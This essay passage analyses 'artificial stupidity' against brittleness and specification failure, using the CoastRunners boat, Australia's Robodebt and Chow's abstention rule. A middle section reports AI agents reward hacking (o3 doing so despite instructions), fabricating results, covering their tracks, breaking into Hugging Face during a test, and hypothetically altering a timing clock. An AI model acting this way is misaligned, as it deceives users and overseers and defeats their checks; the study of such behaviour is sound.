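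Knowing what is normal can also cause errors. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested models on pictures that defy ordinary expectations, as a blue banana would. Most models scored only around 30% on questions about color, which is normally easy to see. The paper attributes this to the models' reliance on which things usually go together. Bananas are usually yellow, but a person who expects yellow can still see that a banana is blue. Adding more facts about the normal world, as Cyc's staff did, would not help with this kind of error.

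### Is every such error a shift?

Many researchers would reject the distinction. In their view, the asthma rule is also a failure under changed conditions, because asthmatics lose their intensive care once a hospital acts on the model. D'Amour and his co-authors describe this as a common explanation of why models fail in use, and cite the 2015 paper on the asthma rule as an example. They object only that it does not explain every failure. A mismatch between training and use should give identically trained models the same defects, but underspecified models have different ones.

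This view is correct if the "conditions" include treatment. The definition used here includes only the range and mix of cases, and there are practical reasons to keep it that narrow.

One reason is that the two problems are not detected in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues mention that training a second model to tell new data from old can show whether they differ. Such a model could flag overturned buses and 40-year-old customers, but not the next asthmatic to arrive at the hospital, because she looks like the asthmatics in the records. The remedies differ too. More varied pictures can make a classifier less brittle, but more records of the same kind would not remove the asthma rule.

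Other errors occur without any change in conditions. Amazon developed a hiring tool that learned to favor men from the company's past decisions. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer a woman's sex from the name of an all-women college. If Amazon had used the tool on the same sort of applicants, for the same jobs, in the same year, it would still have favored men, and most people would still have objected. This counts as a shift only if Amazon's records are compared with those of an imaginary company that had hired fairly. By that standard every bad decision is a shift, and the word no longer helps an engineer decide what to repair.

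## How does it differ from specification failure?

Amazon wanted its hiring tool to find strong applicants, but its engineers trained the tool on the résumés of past hires, so in practice its objective was to give high ratings to applicants who resembled those hires. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes this as a misspecification. The tool could meet this objective very well and still mark down a résumé for containing the phrase "women's chess club captain".

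A specification failure is a gap between a system's objective and what its designers or users wanted. This could explain many decisions people find stupid. If it explained all of them, "artificial stupidity" would only be a new name for specification failure, and the remedy would be to write better objectives.

### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished three kinds of specification in a 2018 blog post. Rudner and Toner explain them with a robot that has to move a mug:

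- The ideal specification is a hypothetical description of everything the designer wants. The mug should reach its new place within a certain time, and the robot should not break it or anything else.
- The design specification is the objective that the designer actually builds in. It might be a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place.
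- The revealed specification is what the robot turns out to do in use.

Let *U*(*b*) be the value of a behavior *b* under the ideal specification, and *R*(*b*) its score under the design specification. Training optimizes for a high *R*(*b*) because nobody can write down *U*. A specification failure is a behavior for which *R*(*b*) is high and *U*(*b*) is low. If both are low, the system has also failed under the design specification, and the failure has another cause.

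In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues had already used a similar test to sort safety problems. They built small simulated worlds, each with a reward for the program to earn and a second measure of performance hidden from it. They called a problem one of specification if the reward differed from the hidden measure, and one of robustness if the two matched but the program could still do badly. Robustness problems include changes in conditions after training, which expose brittleness.

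A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct specification. DeepMind (2022) calls this goal misgeneralization. The system's skills carry over to new situations but its goal does not, so it competently does the wrong thing. The network that told stars from moons by their position is a simple, related case, since its objective rewarded only correct labels.

### The boat that did not race

The best-known specification failure comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the company trained a program to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The reward was the game's score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the aim of the game. Most people take that aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards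 points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

The program found an isolated lagoon where it could steer in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

An example with invented numbers shows why circling scored more than finishing the race. Suppose every target is worth 10 points, the course has 60 of them, and a race lasts two minutes. A boat that hits every target and finishes earns 600 points. If a circle with three targets takes five seconds, a boat in the lagoon completes 24 circles and earns 24 × 30 = 720 points. A program that maximizes points should therefore stay in the lagoon.

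DeepMind (2020) explains the fault as one of reward shaping, which means giving a program small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which behavior is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential is a number attached to each position, such as the boat's distance along the course in meters. If we ignore the discount that designers often apply to later rewards, a potential-based reward for a move is the potential after the move minus the potential before it. A boat that goes from 200 meters to 230, back to 215 and back to 200 earns

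(230 − 200) + (215 − 230) + (200 − 215) = 30 − 15 − 15 = 0

Any other circle also earns nothing, because it ends where it began, while a boat that completes a 1,000-meter course earns 1,000. This change would remove the reason to circle without giving the program any more knowledge of racing.

Whether circling was stupid depends on the task. It is an absurd way to win a race, but a person who knew about the lagoon and was paid by the point might do the same. OpenAI does not report whether its human players knew about the lagoon. They had the same scoring system, but anyone playing a boat-racing game also assumes that the boats should finish the race.

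OpenAI suggested that a program trained on many similar games might infer a "common sense" reward that favored finishing, since racing games usually have that goal. But the program could also infer the wrong reward. If driving off the road brings only a small penalty in most racing games, the program might give it little weight in a new setting where the stakes are higher.

### Robodebt

Specification failures do not require a computer. Rudner and Toner mention a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handler gave it fish for bringing him trash. It hid the trash in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces, which earned it more fish. In *AI and safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Alexander (2018) writes that the gap between ideal and revealed specifications also occurs outside machine learning, and even outside software.

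Australia's Robodebt scheme involved software but no learning. The government wanted to recover benefits from people who had earned more than they reported. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people connected with the scheme, sets out the procedure:

1. The Department of Human Services took a person's employment income for a whole tax year from tax office records.
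2. It divided this income equally among the year's 26 fortnights.
3. It compared the average with the income that the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to show that the report had been correct.
5. If the person could not do so, it demanded repayment of the benefits that the supposed extra income would have ruled out.

Two people might have the same annual income. One earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The other earns A$1,000 a fortnight all year but claims benefits for the second half, dishonestly reporting no income.

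| | Honest claimant | Dishonest claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each of the first 13 fortnights | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income in each of the last 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Annual income | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Average over 26 fortnights | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income reported while on benefits | A$0 | A$0 |

The average is right for the dishonest claimant but wrong in every fortnight for the honest one. In the 13 fortnights when she had no income, the scheme would count A$1,000. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 (real benefit rules are more complicated). An income of A$1,000 would cut it by A$450, so the scheme would calculate an overpayment of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850. She owes nothing, but the scheme cannot use the annual figure to distinguish her from the dishonest claimant, who does owe money.

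Deanna Amato's case was much like hers. She had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit for the next six, but the department averaged her pay over the whole year. Her 2019 court case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful. Peter Whiteford, who analyzed benefit data for the official inquiry, tells her story in an article on Austaxpolicy, an Australian tax policy blog. He found that, among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over a year. Of those whose income varied, more than 90% had periods when it differed from their average by over A$100 a fortnight. He concluded that averaging "lacks basic common sense".

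The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Some supposed overpayments dated back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people could face demands for evidence about work done years earlier. Extracts from the inquiry's report on Self-Employed Australia's website suggest that internal legal advice assumed a debt produced by averaging also showed that the person had failed to report a change in income, which could bring a penalty.

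The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that averaging often gave inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income. In his statement as prime minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quoted the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". After a class action settlement in 2020, the government reduced all debts based wholly or partly on averaging to zero.

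Robodebt falls outside the definition of artificial stupidity because no part of it learned from data, although its demands look just as foolish. Anyone who saw its rule could also find the fault with simple arithmetic, which is not true of most learned systems. The Royal Commission recommended that departments disclose the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. This works well for a division by 26, but experts would have learned very little from the 600 weights of the pneumonia project's neural network.

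### Is artificial stupidity only specification failure?

The asthma rule best supports the view that artificial stupidity is just specification failure. The model was right by its own objective, because it predicted deaths under the usual treatment, but doctors needed to know the risk without that treatment.

Rudner and Toner advise policymakers to ask what objective a system has and what perverse behavior that objective could encourage. A hospital director who asked these questions about the pneumonia model would have learned that it predicted deaths among hospitalized patients, and might have hesitated to use it to send people home.

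A better objective alone would not have repaired the pneumonia model, however. If the designers had asked for each patient's risk of death at home, the computer could not have checked any estimate, because it had records only of hospital patients. The boat's designers could have fixed their program by changing the reward, but the pneumonia model also needed physicians' knowledge of asthma, which its records did not contain.

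The uniform firm's height formula had a good objective. If the data had included even one 40-year-old who was 170 cm tall, the formula's sum of squared errors would have jumped from 1.20 to over 20,000, enough to rule it out under that objective. The designers had chosen the right thing to measure, but the system lacked something that everybody knows.

Someone who defends the specification view could count the training data as part of the specification, as Rudner and Toner in effect do with Amazon's résumés. On that reading, the firm misspecified its task by measuring children and no one else. This use of the word is consistent, but it treats choosing the wrong objective and having too few records as the same mistake, even though engineers would fix them differently.

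A more basic reply is that people fill gaps in their instructions without being asked. Imagine that a hospital manager gives a young doctor the pneumonia records and asks which kinds of patients can safely go home, without mentioning intensive care. The doctor sees that few asthmatics died, finds this odd, and asks how the hospital treated them. Her instructions had the same gap as the model's objective, but it did no harm because she noticed it.

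Every instruction has such gaps. A full specification for moving the mug would have to cover hot tea, a sleeping cat and a guest who reaches for the sugar at the wrong moment. Kant's regress suggests that the list would never be complete. A person asked to move the mug leaves the cat alone without being told. The gap in the specification explains why a case calls for judgment, and artificial stupidity is the lack of that judgment. The two often occur together because a gap usually goes unnoticed when a sensible person does the work.

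A formula, like a thermometer, is not to blame for failing to fill gaps in its specification. The blame belongs to the people who let it make the decision. They need to know what it cannot do so that they can do that part themselves or find a system that can.

Researchers have tried to build systems that fill some of the gaps. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes learning users' intentions from data instead of writing them down, much as image classifiers learn what distinguishes cats from dogs. It explicitly assumes that a system can learn those intentions accurately enough. Another method, inverse reward design, has the system treat its objective as evidence of what the designers wanted rather than as a complete statement of it. A boat program using this method might take into account that its designers chose the score with a race in mind, and so treat points earned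 in a lagoon as weak evidence of success. Rudner and Toner report that the method makes systems more cautious in unfamiliar situations, but that neither it nor learning from human feedback guarantees that a system will do what its designers wanted.

### Knowing what was wanted and doing something else

People do not always fill the gaps in an instruction either, even when they know its purpose. Rudner and Toner describe managers who want their staff to understand a subject, and so require everyone to attend an annual training session. The staff know the managers want them to learn something, but they are only required to attend, so they turn up and mostly ignore the session.

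Learned systems can now fail in a similar way. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not intend. The boat program, an early example, learned only from the game and its score and could not have explained what a race was. A language model has trained on a great deal of text about races, exams and cheating, so it can often describe what a user wants.

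In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, published a report on reward hacking by recent models. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* tried five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on four tests, including versions of a METR research task and of a chess test from another research group, Palisade. Its results agreed with METR's and Palisade's. OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked by far the most, often even when instructed not to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the five models tested, judged the answers using a single prompt, so the exact ranking is somewhat uncertain.

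The boat's designers never told their program to finish the race, but o3's users stated their wishes in plain English, so o3 did not need common sense to infer them. Since the instruction was sound, a likely source of the problem is earlier training that rewarded high scores however the model obtained them. If so, reward hacking is still a specification failure, but the fault is in the developer's training objective rather than the user's request.

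All five models are old now, but the behavior has continued in newer ones. In May 2026, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents fabricated results, and some tried to cover their tracks. Concealment is better evidence of knowledge than a correct answer to a question about rules, because an agent can hardly choose what to hide without some information about what its users would object to. It is not proof, since training might produce a habit of removing traces simply because doing so was rewarded. The 44 incidents also do not show how common such behavior is, because that would require a count of the tasks that went as intended.

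During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. METR's investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) likewise describes the attack as part of the agents' research into the scoring system.

A model may be able to recite a rule but lack judgment in Kant's sense, because it cannot tell that the rule covers the case at hand. Testers can check for this by asking about the particular step rather than about cheating in general. Suppose a model is told to make a program run faster and instead alters the clock that times it. The testers could show another copy of the model the same situation and ask whether the user would accept the altered clock. If the answer is yes, the model lacks judgment that almost anyone would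 have, which is artificial stupidity. If the answer is no, the model has the knowledge but does not act on it.

A third result is possible, because a question can draw a model's attention, like a person's, to something it would otherwise have missed. The testers could check by asking the question before setting the task. If the model then leaves the clock alone, it had the knowledge but did not use it without a prompt, which is close to lacking judgment. If it alters the clock anyway, reminders are not enough. o3's hacking despite instructions suggests the latter, at least for that model and those tests.

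Governments can also fail to act on what their own staff know. Before the cabinet committee approved Robodebt in 2015, the Department of Social Services advised that using averages in this way was unlawful. The proposal to the committee mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal, and that in 2017 another intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It also found that there was not enough admissible evidence to prove criminal offenses. More common sense about casual work would have done little to fix the program, because officials had already pointed out its legal fault.

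The same holds for a model that cheats knowingly. Its developers have to change what its training rewards or block its access to the clock, because teaching it again what users want would not help. Reward hacking of this kind therefore belongs with specification failure in the comparison below, even though the model can state the missing part of the objective.

| | What is missing | How it shows | What repairs it |
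|---|---|---|---|
| **Brittleness** | Training cases like the new one | The error disappears when testers restore the training conditions | More varied training cases, or a limit on where people use the system |
| **Specification failure** | Part of what people wanted, which the objective leaves out | The system scores well by its objective, but the people who set it reject the result | A better objective, or limits on how the system can earn its score |
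| **Artificial stupidity** | Knowledge or judgment that people would bring to the decision | Most people reject the decision at once, and the system cannot tell that anything is wrong | Supplying what is missing, through constraints, better sources of knowledge or a person who checks |

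## Can common sense be built into a model by constraints?

The simplest way to keep a model from giving a foolish answer is to let it decline to answer. Warmerdam proposed this in a 2019 talk, and searchHub summarizes it as "If we don't know, don't predict!" Warmerdam also proposed filtering a model's inputs, setting in advance how its output may change with an input, and running two models so that a person can decide the cases where they disagree.

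### When to decline an answer

A system abstains when it declines to answer and passes the case on. Warmerdam pictures a "won't predict" zone between two classes, so that a company automates a decision only when the model is nearly sure of one class or the other. How wide the zone should be depends on costs. Suppose the uniform firm loses $20 when it sends trousers in the wrong size, and pays $2 for an employee to phone the customer first. If an error counts as 1, abstaining costs *c* = 2/20 = 0.1. The firm can then work out when to answer:

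1. Let *p* be the probability that the model's most likely answer is right. Giving that answer costs 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, so the expected cost is 1 − *p*.
2. Abstaining costs *c*, whatever the truth is.
3. Answering is therefore at least as cheap when 1 − *p* ≤ *c*, which means *p* ≥ 1 − *c*.

With *c* = 0.1, the system should answer only if its top probability is at least 0.9. Engineers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who analyzed the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost vary by case, so the firm could accept less certainty on a Sunday, when phoning costs more. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the model only needs to put *p* on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same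 answer.

Reducing the model's errors also reduces the number of answers it gives. Suppose the firm receives 1,000 orders. The model has a 98% chance of being right on each of 600 orders, 92% on each of another 200, 80% on each of another 100 and 60% on each of the last 100.

| Lowest probability at which the model answers | Orders answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Total cost at *c* = 0.1 |
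|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 1,000 | 88 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 0.7 | 900 | 48 | 5.3% | 58 |
| **0.9** | **800** | **28** | **3.5%** | **48** |
| 0.95 | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 52 |

A stricter threshold always lowers the error rate here, but above 0.9 the extra phone calls cost more than the errors they prevent. Engineers call the share of cases a system answers its coverage. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), describes a system as useless in practice if it answers nearly every case but does so badly, or if it answers well but hardly ever.

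Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule did poorly when the estimates were very inaccurate. If the 600 orders rated at 98% were right only 85% of the time, the firm would make 90 errors at a cost of 90, while phoning all 600 customers would have cost 60.

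The asthma rule is harder to detect because its probabilities match the hospital's records. In the invented example, 93.5% of patients with asthma survived, compared with 88.8% of the others. With *c* = 0.1, the system would confidently predict survival for every patient with asthma and refer everyone else to a doctor.

### Confidence far from the data

Many models become more certain as a case becomes stranger. Suppose the uniform firm sells two children's sizes, small and large, and fits a logistic regression to its orders for children aged 4 to 10. The model gives the probability that a customer needs the large size as

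*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(8 − age))

At age 8, the probability *p* is 0.5. At age 10 it is 0.88, just under the threshold of 0.9, so an employee phones the parents. For the 40-year-old teacher, *p* equals 1 to thirteen decimal places, so the firm cuts her a pair of large children's trousers without phoning.

Warmerdam used colored dots to show an audience the same thing. He trained a classifier on three groups of dots and blanked out the borders between them, where its confidence was low. When he zoomed out, the classifier was still assigning colors with high confidence to areas far from any dot. He warned that logistic regression, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and deep learning all have this problem.

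Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved it for a very common family of neural networks. A ReLU is a unit that passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The proof runs roughly like this:

1. A network of such units divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within a region, each class's score is a linear function of the input, plus a constant.
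2. Take an input *x* and multiply it by a larger and larger number *α*. Beyond some point, *αx* stays in the same region for good.
3. In that region the score of class *k* is *α*(*v*<sub>*k*</sub> · *x*) + *a*<sub>*k*</sub>, where *v*<sub>*k*</sub> and *a*<sub>*k*</sub> are fixed. The gaps between the scores therefore grow with *α*.
4. Softmax turns the growing lead of the top class into a probability that approaches 1.

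This holds in almost every direction, under a mild condition that ordinary training practically always meets. A threshold on the network's confidence cannot catch these inputs, because its confidence on them is very high. The theorem does not apply directly to pictures, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. For these, Hein and colleagues added random noise to the training pictures and trained the network to give every class equal probability on noise. The network's confidence fell on noise and on unrelated kinds of pictures. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes another fix, an extra class that becomes the most probable far from the data.

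Warmerdam's solution leaves the model as it is and puts an outlier check in front of it. The uniform firm could measure how far a customer's age is from the nearest age in its records and stop the order if the gap is more than two years. Only orders that pass would reach the model and Chow's rule. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that most classifiers need a separate check because they learn how the answer depends on the input, not which inputs are common. A separate check also works with any model, and an employee can see why it stopped an order.

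An outlier check can use only what the records contain. Warmerdam retells a nurse's story about a hormone that hospitals sometimes give women during childbirth. He believed that the research on doses came from the 1970s and covered American women aged about 19 to 21. An outlier check could stop an automatic dose for a woman of 38, but only if the data include her age. With many columns, it becomes hard to measure what is unusual, and Warmerdam concedes that detecting outliers is "not necessarily a solved problem".

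### Language models that should decline

A language model can abstain by saying that it does not know or by asking for a missing detail. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models do this, using more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. In one example, a dog's owner says the vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. A sensible person would ask what the dog weighs. The researchers also made ordinary mathematics problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

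How often models abstained on such questions ranged from nearly always, in a set about things nobody knows, to almost never, in a set of medical questions. Larger Llama models did hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. These reasoning models often expressed doubt as they worked and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. Instructions on when to abstain helped, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubted that they fixed the underlying problem. A small language model classified which replies were abstentions, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people checked.

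The models in that test, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. *Twin Worlds* (2026) and *PhantomBench* (2026) still describe abstention as a weakness, but both rely on the 2025 results. *TIAR* (2026) trained a small open model to abstain and reports that this narrowed the gap to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which suggests that leading models had by then become better at abstaining than small ones. Test scores may also poorly predict how models perform in real use. *EARS* (2026) notes that tests usually fix in advance what counts as answerable, while in practice this depends on the system and what its users ask.

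Training that rewards only correct answers encourages guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally that a problem cannot be solved but fail to abstain, so the failure seems more likely to come from rewards than from ignorance.

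Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, changed the rewards to 1 for success, *r* for abstaining and 0 for an error. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* earns *p* on average, so the model should abstain when *p* is below *r*. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − *r*. But with standard training methods, the new rewards could teach a program to abstain every time. In a maze game with *r* = 0.4, the program soon always went to a nearby safe square and stopped looking for the exit. Once it hardly ever tried, it had almost no successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues therefore trained their models to maximize

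(1 − *r*) × log(probability of success) + *r* × log(1 − probability of error)

The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes less likely, so the model still has an incentive to try. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, a small model trained this way with *r* = 0.8 gave wrong answers to 8.9% of the problems, compared with 79.1% after ordinary training, and its success rate was only 3.1 points lower. These figures imply that it declined at least 73% of the problems and that at least a third of the answers it gave were wrong. A model that judged its own chances correctly would have been wrong at most a fifth of the time, so the training left this one overconfident even though it removed most of the guessing.

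### Filtering out a sensitive attribute

A model can also be confident about cases well within the range of its data because it relies on information it should ignore. Deleting the column containing that information is often not enough, as Amazon found when its hiring tool inferred applicants' sex from the names of colleges. Warmerdam's second proposal is to remove the information from the remaining columns as well, which a projection does for linear relationships.

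Let *s* be the list of values of the sensitive attribute, with one entry per person, and *x* another column for the same people. The product *x* · *s* means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The aim is to subtract from *x* the multiple *b* of *s* that leaves no linear relationship with *s*:

(*x* − *bs*) · *s* = 0, so *b* = (*x* · *s*) / (*s* · *s*)

The filtered column is *x* − ((*x* · *s*)/(*s* · *s*))*s*. (The entries of *s* should average zero. If they do not, the programmer first subtracts their average.)

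Suppose two men and two women apply for a job, with *s* = (1, 1, −1, −1). Their years of experience, measured from the average, are *x* = (3, 1, −1, −3). Then *x* · *s* = 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 8 and *s* · *s* = 4, so *b* = 2, and the filtered column is

(3, 1, −1, −3) − 2 × (1, 1, −1, −1) = (1, −1, 1, −1)

Before filtering, the men averaged 2 years above the mean and the women 2 years below it. Afterward, both groups average zero, but the more experienced man is still 2 years ahead of the other man, and the same is true of the women.

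The filter removes only linear traces. If the column had been (3, −3, 1, −1), its product with *s* would already be zero and the filter would change nothing. Yet its squares, 9, 9, 1 and 1, separate the men from the women perfectly. Columns can also reveal the attribute when combined. Suppose the data contain another column, (1, −1, −1, 1), which also has no linear relationship with *s*. Multiplying it entry by entry with the filtered column (1, −1, 1, −1) gives (1, 1, −1, −1), which is *s* itself. A linear model cannot multiply columns, but a neural network or a decision tree can learn to combine them to the same effect.

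In the Boston housing data, filtering the other columns against *B*, which is a parabolic function, would remove only what is linearly related to *B*. Differences between towns with the same value of *B* could remain.

Filtering can make a model much less accurate. Suppose managers had rated the four applicants exactly by experience, at 3, 1, −1 and −3. The original column predicts these ratings perfectly. With the filtered column, the best linear prediction is (1, −1, 1, −1), and the sum of squared errors is 16, not much better than the 20 from predicting the average for everyone. In the summary *Artificial Stupidity*, Van der Laken finds such losses unsurprising, since the model no longer follows the biased data so closely, and adds that companies' incentives often favor the more accurate model.

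Whether the loss matters depends on why the groups differed. If the managers had favored men, much of the lost accuracy was in copying their preference. But if a model sets the dose of a drug by body weight, removing the part of weight that is related to sex could give both men and women the wrong dose. In either case, the programmer needs the sensitive column to filter the others. For this reason, Warmerdam was glad that the Boston data include a column on race, and searchHub complains that companies can use privacy as an excuse for not knowing how their models treat people.

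### Fixing the direction of an effect

Warmerdam wanted to be able to forbid any model in which more smoking leads to better health. A monotonicity constraint does this. For a model *f* with an input *z* and other inputs *x*, the requirement that the output never fall as *z* rises is

*f*(*x*, *z* + *δ*) ≥ *f*(*x*, *z*) for every *x*, every *z* and every *δ* > 0

For smoking and health, the inequality points the other way.

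Programmers can enforce the rule while the computer fits the model. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) used models that add up one curve per input, as the pneumonia project's readable model mostly did. Each curve joins 20 points with straight lines, so it never falls if no point is lower than the one to its left. When a fitting step breaks this order, the computer moves the points' heights to the nearest permitted values. For example, heights of 2, 5, 3 and 6 become 2, 4, 4 and 6. A lattice model replaces the curves with a grid of values over several inputs at once, and the same rule applies to neighboring values.

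In a decision tree, the program rejects any split on *z* that would give the higher values of *z* a lower prediction. It also has to limit the predictions further down each branch, or a later split could undo the ordering.

Wang and Gupta used these constraints to build social norms into models, such as "do not penalize good attributes" and "favor the less fortunate". They call the approach deontological because it restricts what may count against a person, whereas most work on fairness compares results across groups. Their other examples include fines that rise with the time a car is illegally parked and babysitters' pay that rises with the hours they work.

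One experiment used college grades and scores on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, to predict whether law students would pass the bar exam. Without constraints, a neural network sometimes rated worse candidates higher. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, it rated a grade average of 2.7 above one of 3.5. The network was trained on data from 19,064 students, but few of them had such combinations of grades and scores.

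Another experiment used records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. An unconstrained model predicted that people five or six months behind on a payment were less likely to default than people two or three months behind. This pattern was probably noise, because only 122 training examples involved payments three or more months overdue. But a bank that used the model would have rewarded people for paying later. The last experiment ranked teachers' requests for classroom funding, with constraints that favored poorer schools and projects that reached more students.

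| Task | Inputs | Constraints | Test score without constraints | Test score with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 2 | 2 | 94.89% correct | 94.97% correct |
| Credit default | 2 | 1 | 81.55% correct | 81.60% correct |
| Credit default | 24 | 6 | 82.02% correct | 80.86% correct |
| School funding | 28 | 2 | AUC 0.746 | AUC 0.746 |

In three of the four comparisons, the constraints did not measurably reduce accuracy. Wang and Gupta attribute the 1.16-point drop in the larger credit model to chance, because accuracy on the training data hardly changed. That is plausible, but they split the data only once and could have tested this explanation by repeating the experiment with other random splits. As with the two height rules, a developer looking only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the sensible model.

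A constraint of this kind compares cases that are alike in every other input, so, because of Simpson's paradox, it cannot guarantee that poorer schools do at least as well as richer ones on average. The group results still improved in the funding experiment. With all 28 inputs, the largest advantage of any richer group over a poorer one fell from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points.

Applied to asthma, a constraint can correct the direction of the effect but cannot supply its size. Suppose the hospital in the invented example requires that asthma never lower a patient's estimated risk. The records pull the estimates toward 6.5% for asthmatics and 11.2% for other patients. The closest permitted fit gives both groups the same figure, the overall death rate:

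(65 + 1,008) / 10,000 = 10.7%

Constraining the direction of asthma's effect on predicted risk would be enough to keep the asthmatics in the hospital if the hospital sends home only patients with a risk below 8%. With a cutoff of 11%, they would all go home. Their death rate without intensive care is 20%, but no such constraint can recover that number from records that don't show what care patients received, so a physician or a trial has to provide it.

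The model could also learn the same pattern from an unconstrained input. If the records had a column for inhaler prescriptions, the model could give asthma no effect and instead predict a lower risk for everyone prescribed an inhaler. Wang and Gupta warn that the method is fully effective only if the designers find and constrain every relevant input.

A model can satisfy a monotonicity constraint and still make large errors. The uniform firm's line never falls with age, yet it predicts that a 40-year-old customer is 312.4 cm tall. To prevent this, the firm would have to set an upper limit or require the line to level off at 18. Photographs are harder, because neither brightening nor darkening a given pixel should consistently make a pedestrian more likely, so a monotonicity constraint on brightness would not have enabled the jaywalking camera to detect that Dong Mingzhu's face was on a bus.

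The same code will also enforce a bad norm. A bank could use it to prevent its model from ever raising a credit score as the share of Black residents in a neighborhood rises. The value of a constraint therefore depends on how widely people agree with the norm it enforces. Almost anyone would agree that paying a bill early should not count against you, but voters can reasonably dispute whether poorer schools should get priority.

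### Referring cases on which two models differ

Companies that feel they must choose between an accurate model and a fair one can run both. According to *Artificial Stupidity*, Warmerdam suggested automating only the decisions on which the two models agree and sending the rest to a person.

In the example of the four job applicants, the accurate model scores them by the original column and the fair model scores them by the filtered one. Applicants with a positive score get an interview.

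| Applicant | Accurate model | Fair model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 3 | 1 | Interview |
| Man | 1 | −1 | Refer to a person |
| Woman | −1 | 1 | Refer to a person |
| Woman | −3 | −1 | No interview |

The models differ only on the two applicants whose results depend on whether the company compares them with everyone or only with their own sex. Having a recruiter review these two uses the recruiter's time better than a random check would, but the applicants wait longer for an answer and the company automates only half of its decisions.

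As with the judges of the camera's picture, agreement among models is strong evidence only if their errors are independent, and models fitted to the same records are likely to share many errors. Hendrickx and colleagues describe systems that abstain when the models in a group disagree, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that methods based on agreement can miss consistent, systematic errors.

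Fifty copies of an image classifier that differ only in their random seeds may well disagree about a pixelated bus, which is a useful warning. But pneumonia models trained on the same records would probably all treat asthma as protective, because the pattern is in those records. Somebody would already have to suspect the rule to build a model that treats asthma differently.

### Someone has to know what is missing

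People have to name an attribute to filter it, and they have to specify an input and a direction to write a monotonicity constraint. Van der Laken's summary includes the same admission about fairness, that people have to know about a bias to correct it. The pneumonia project's physicians could have written a constraint for asthma immediately, but Caruana and his colleagues had only a suspicion about chest pain, which they could not responsibly have turned into a rule.

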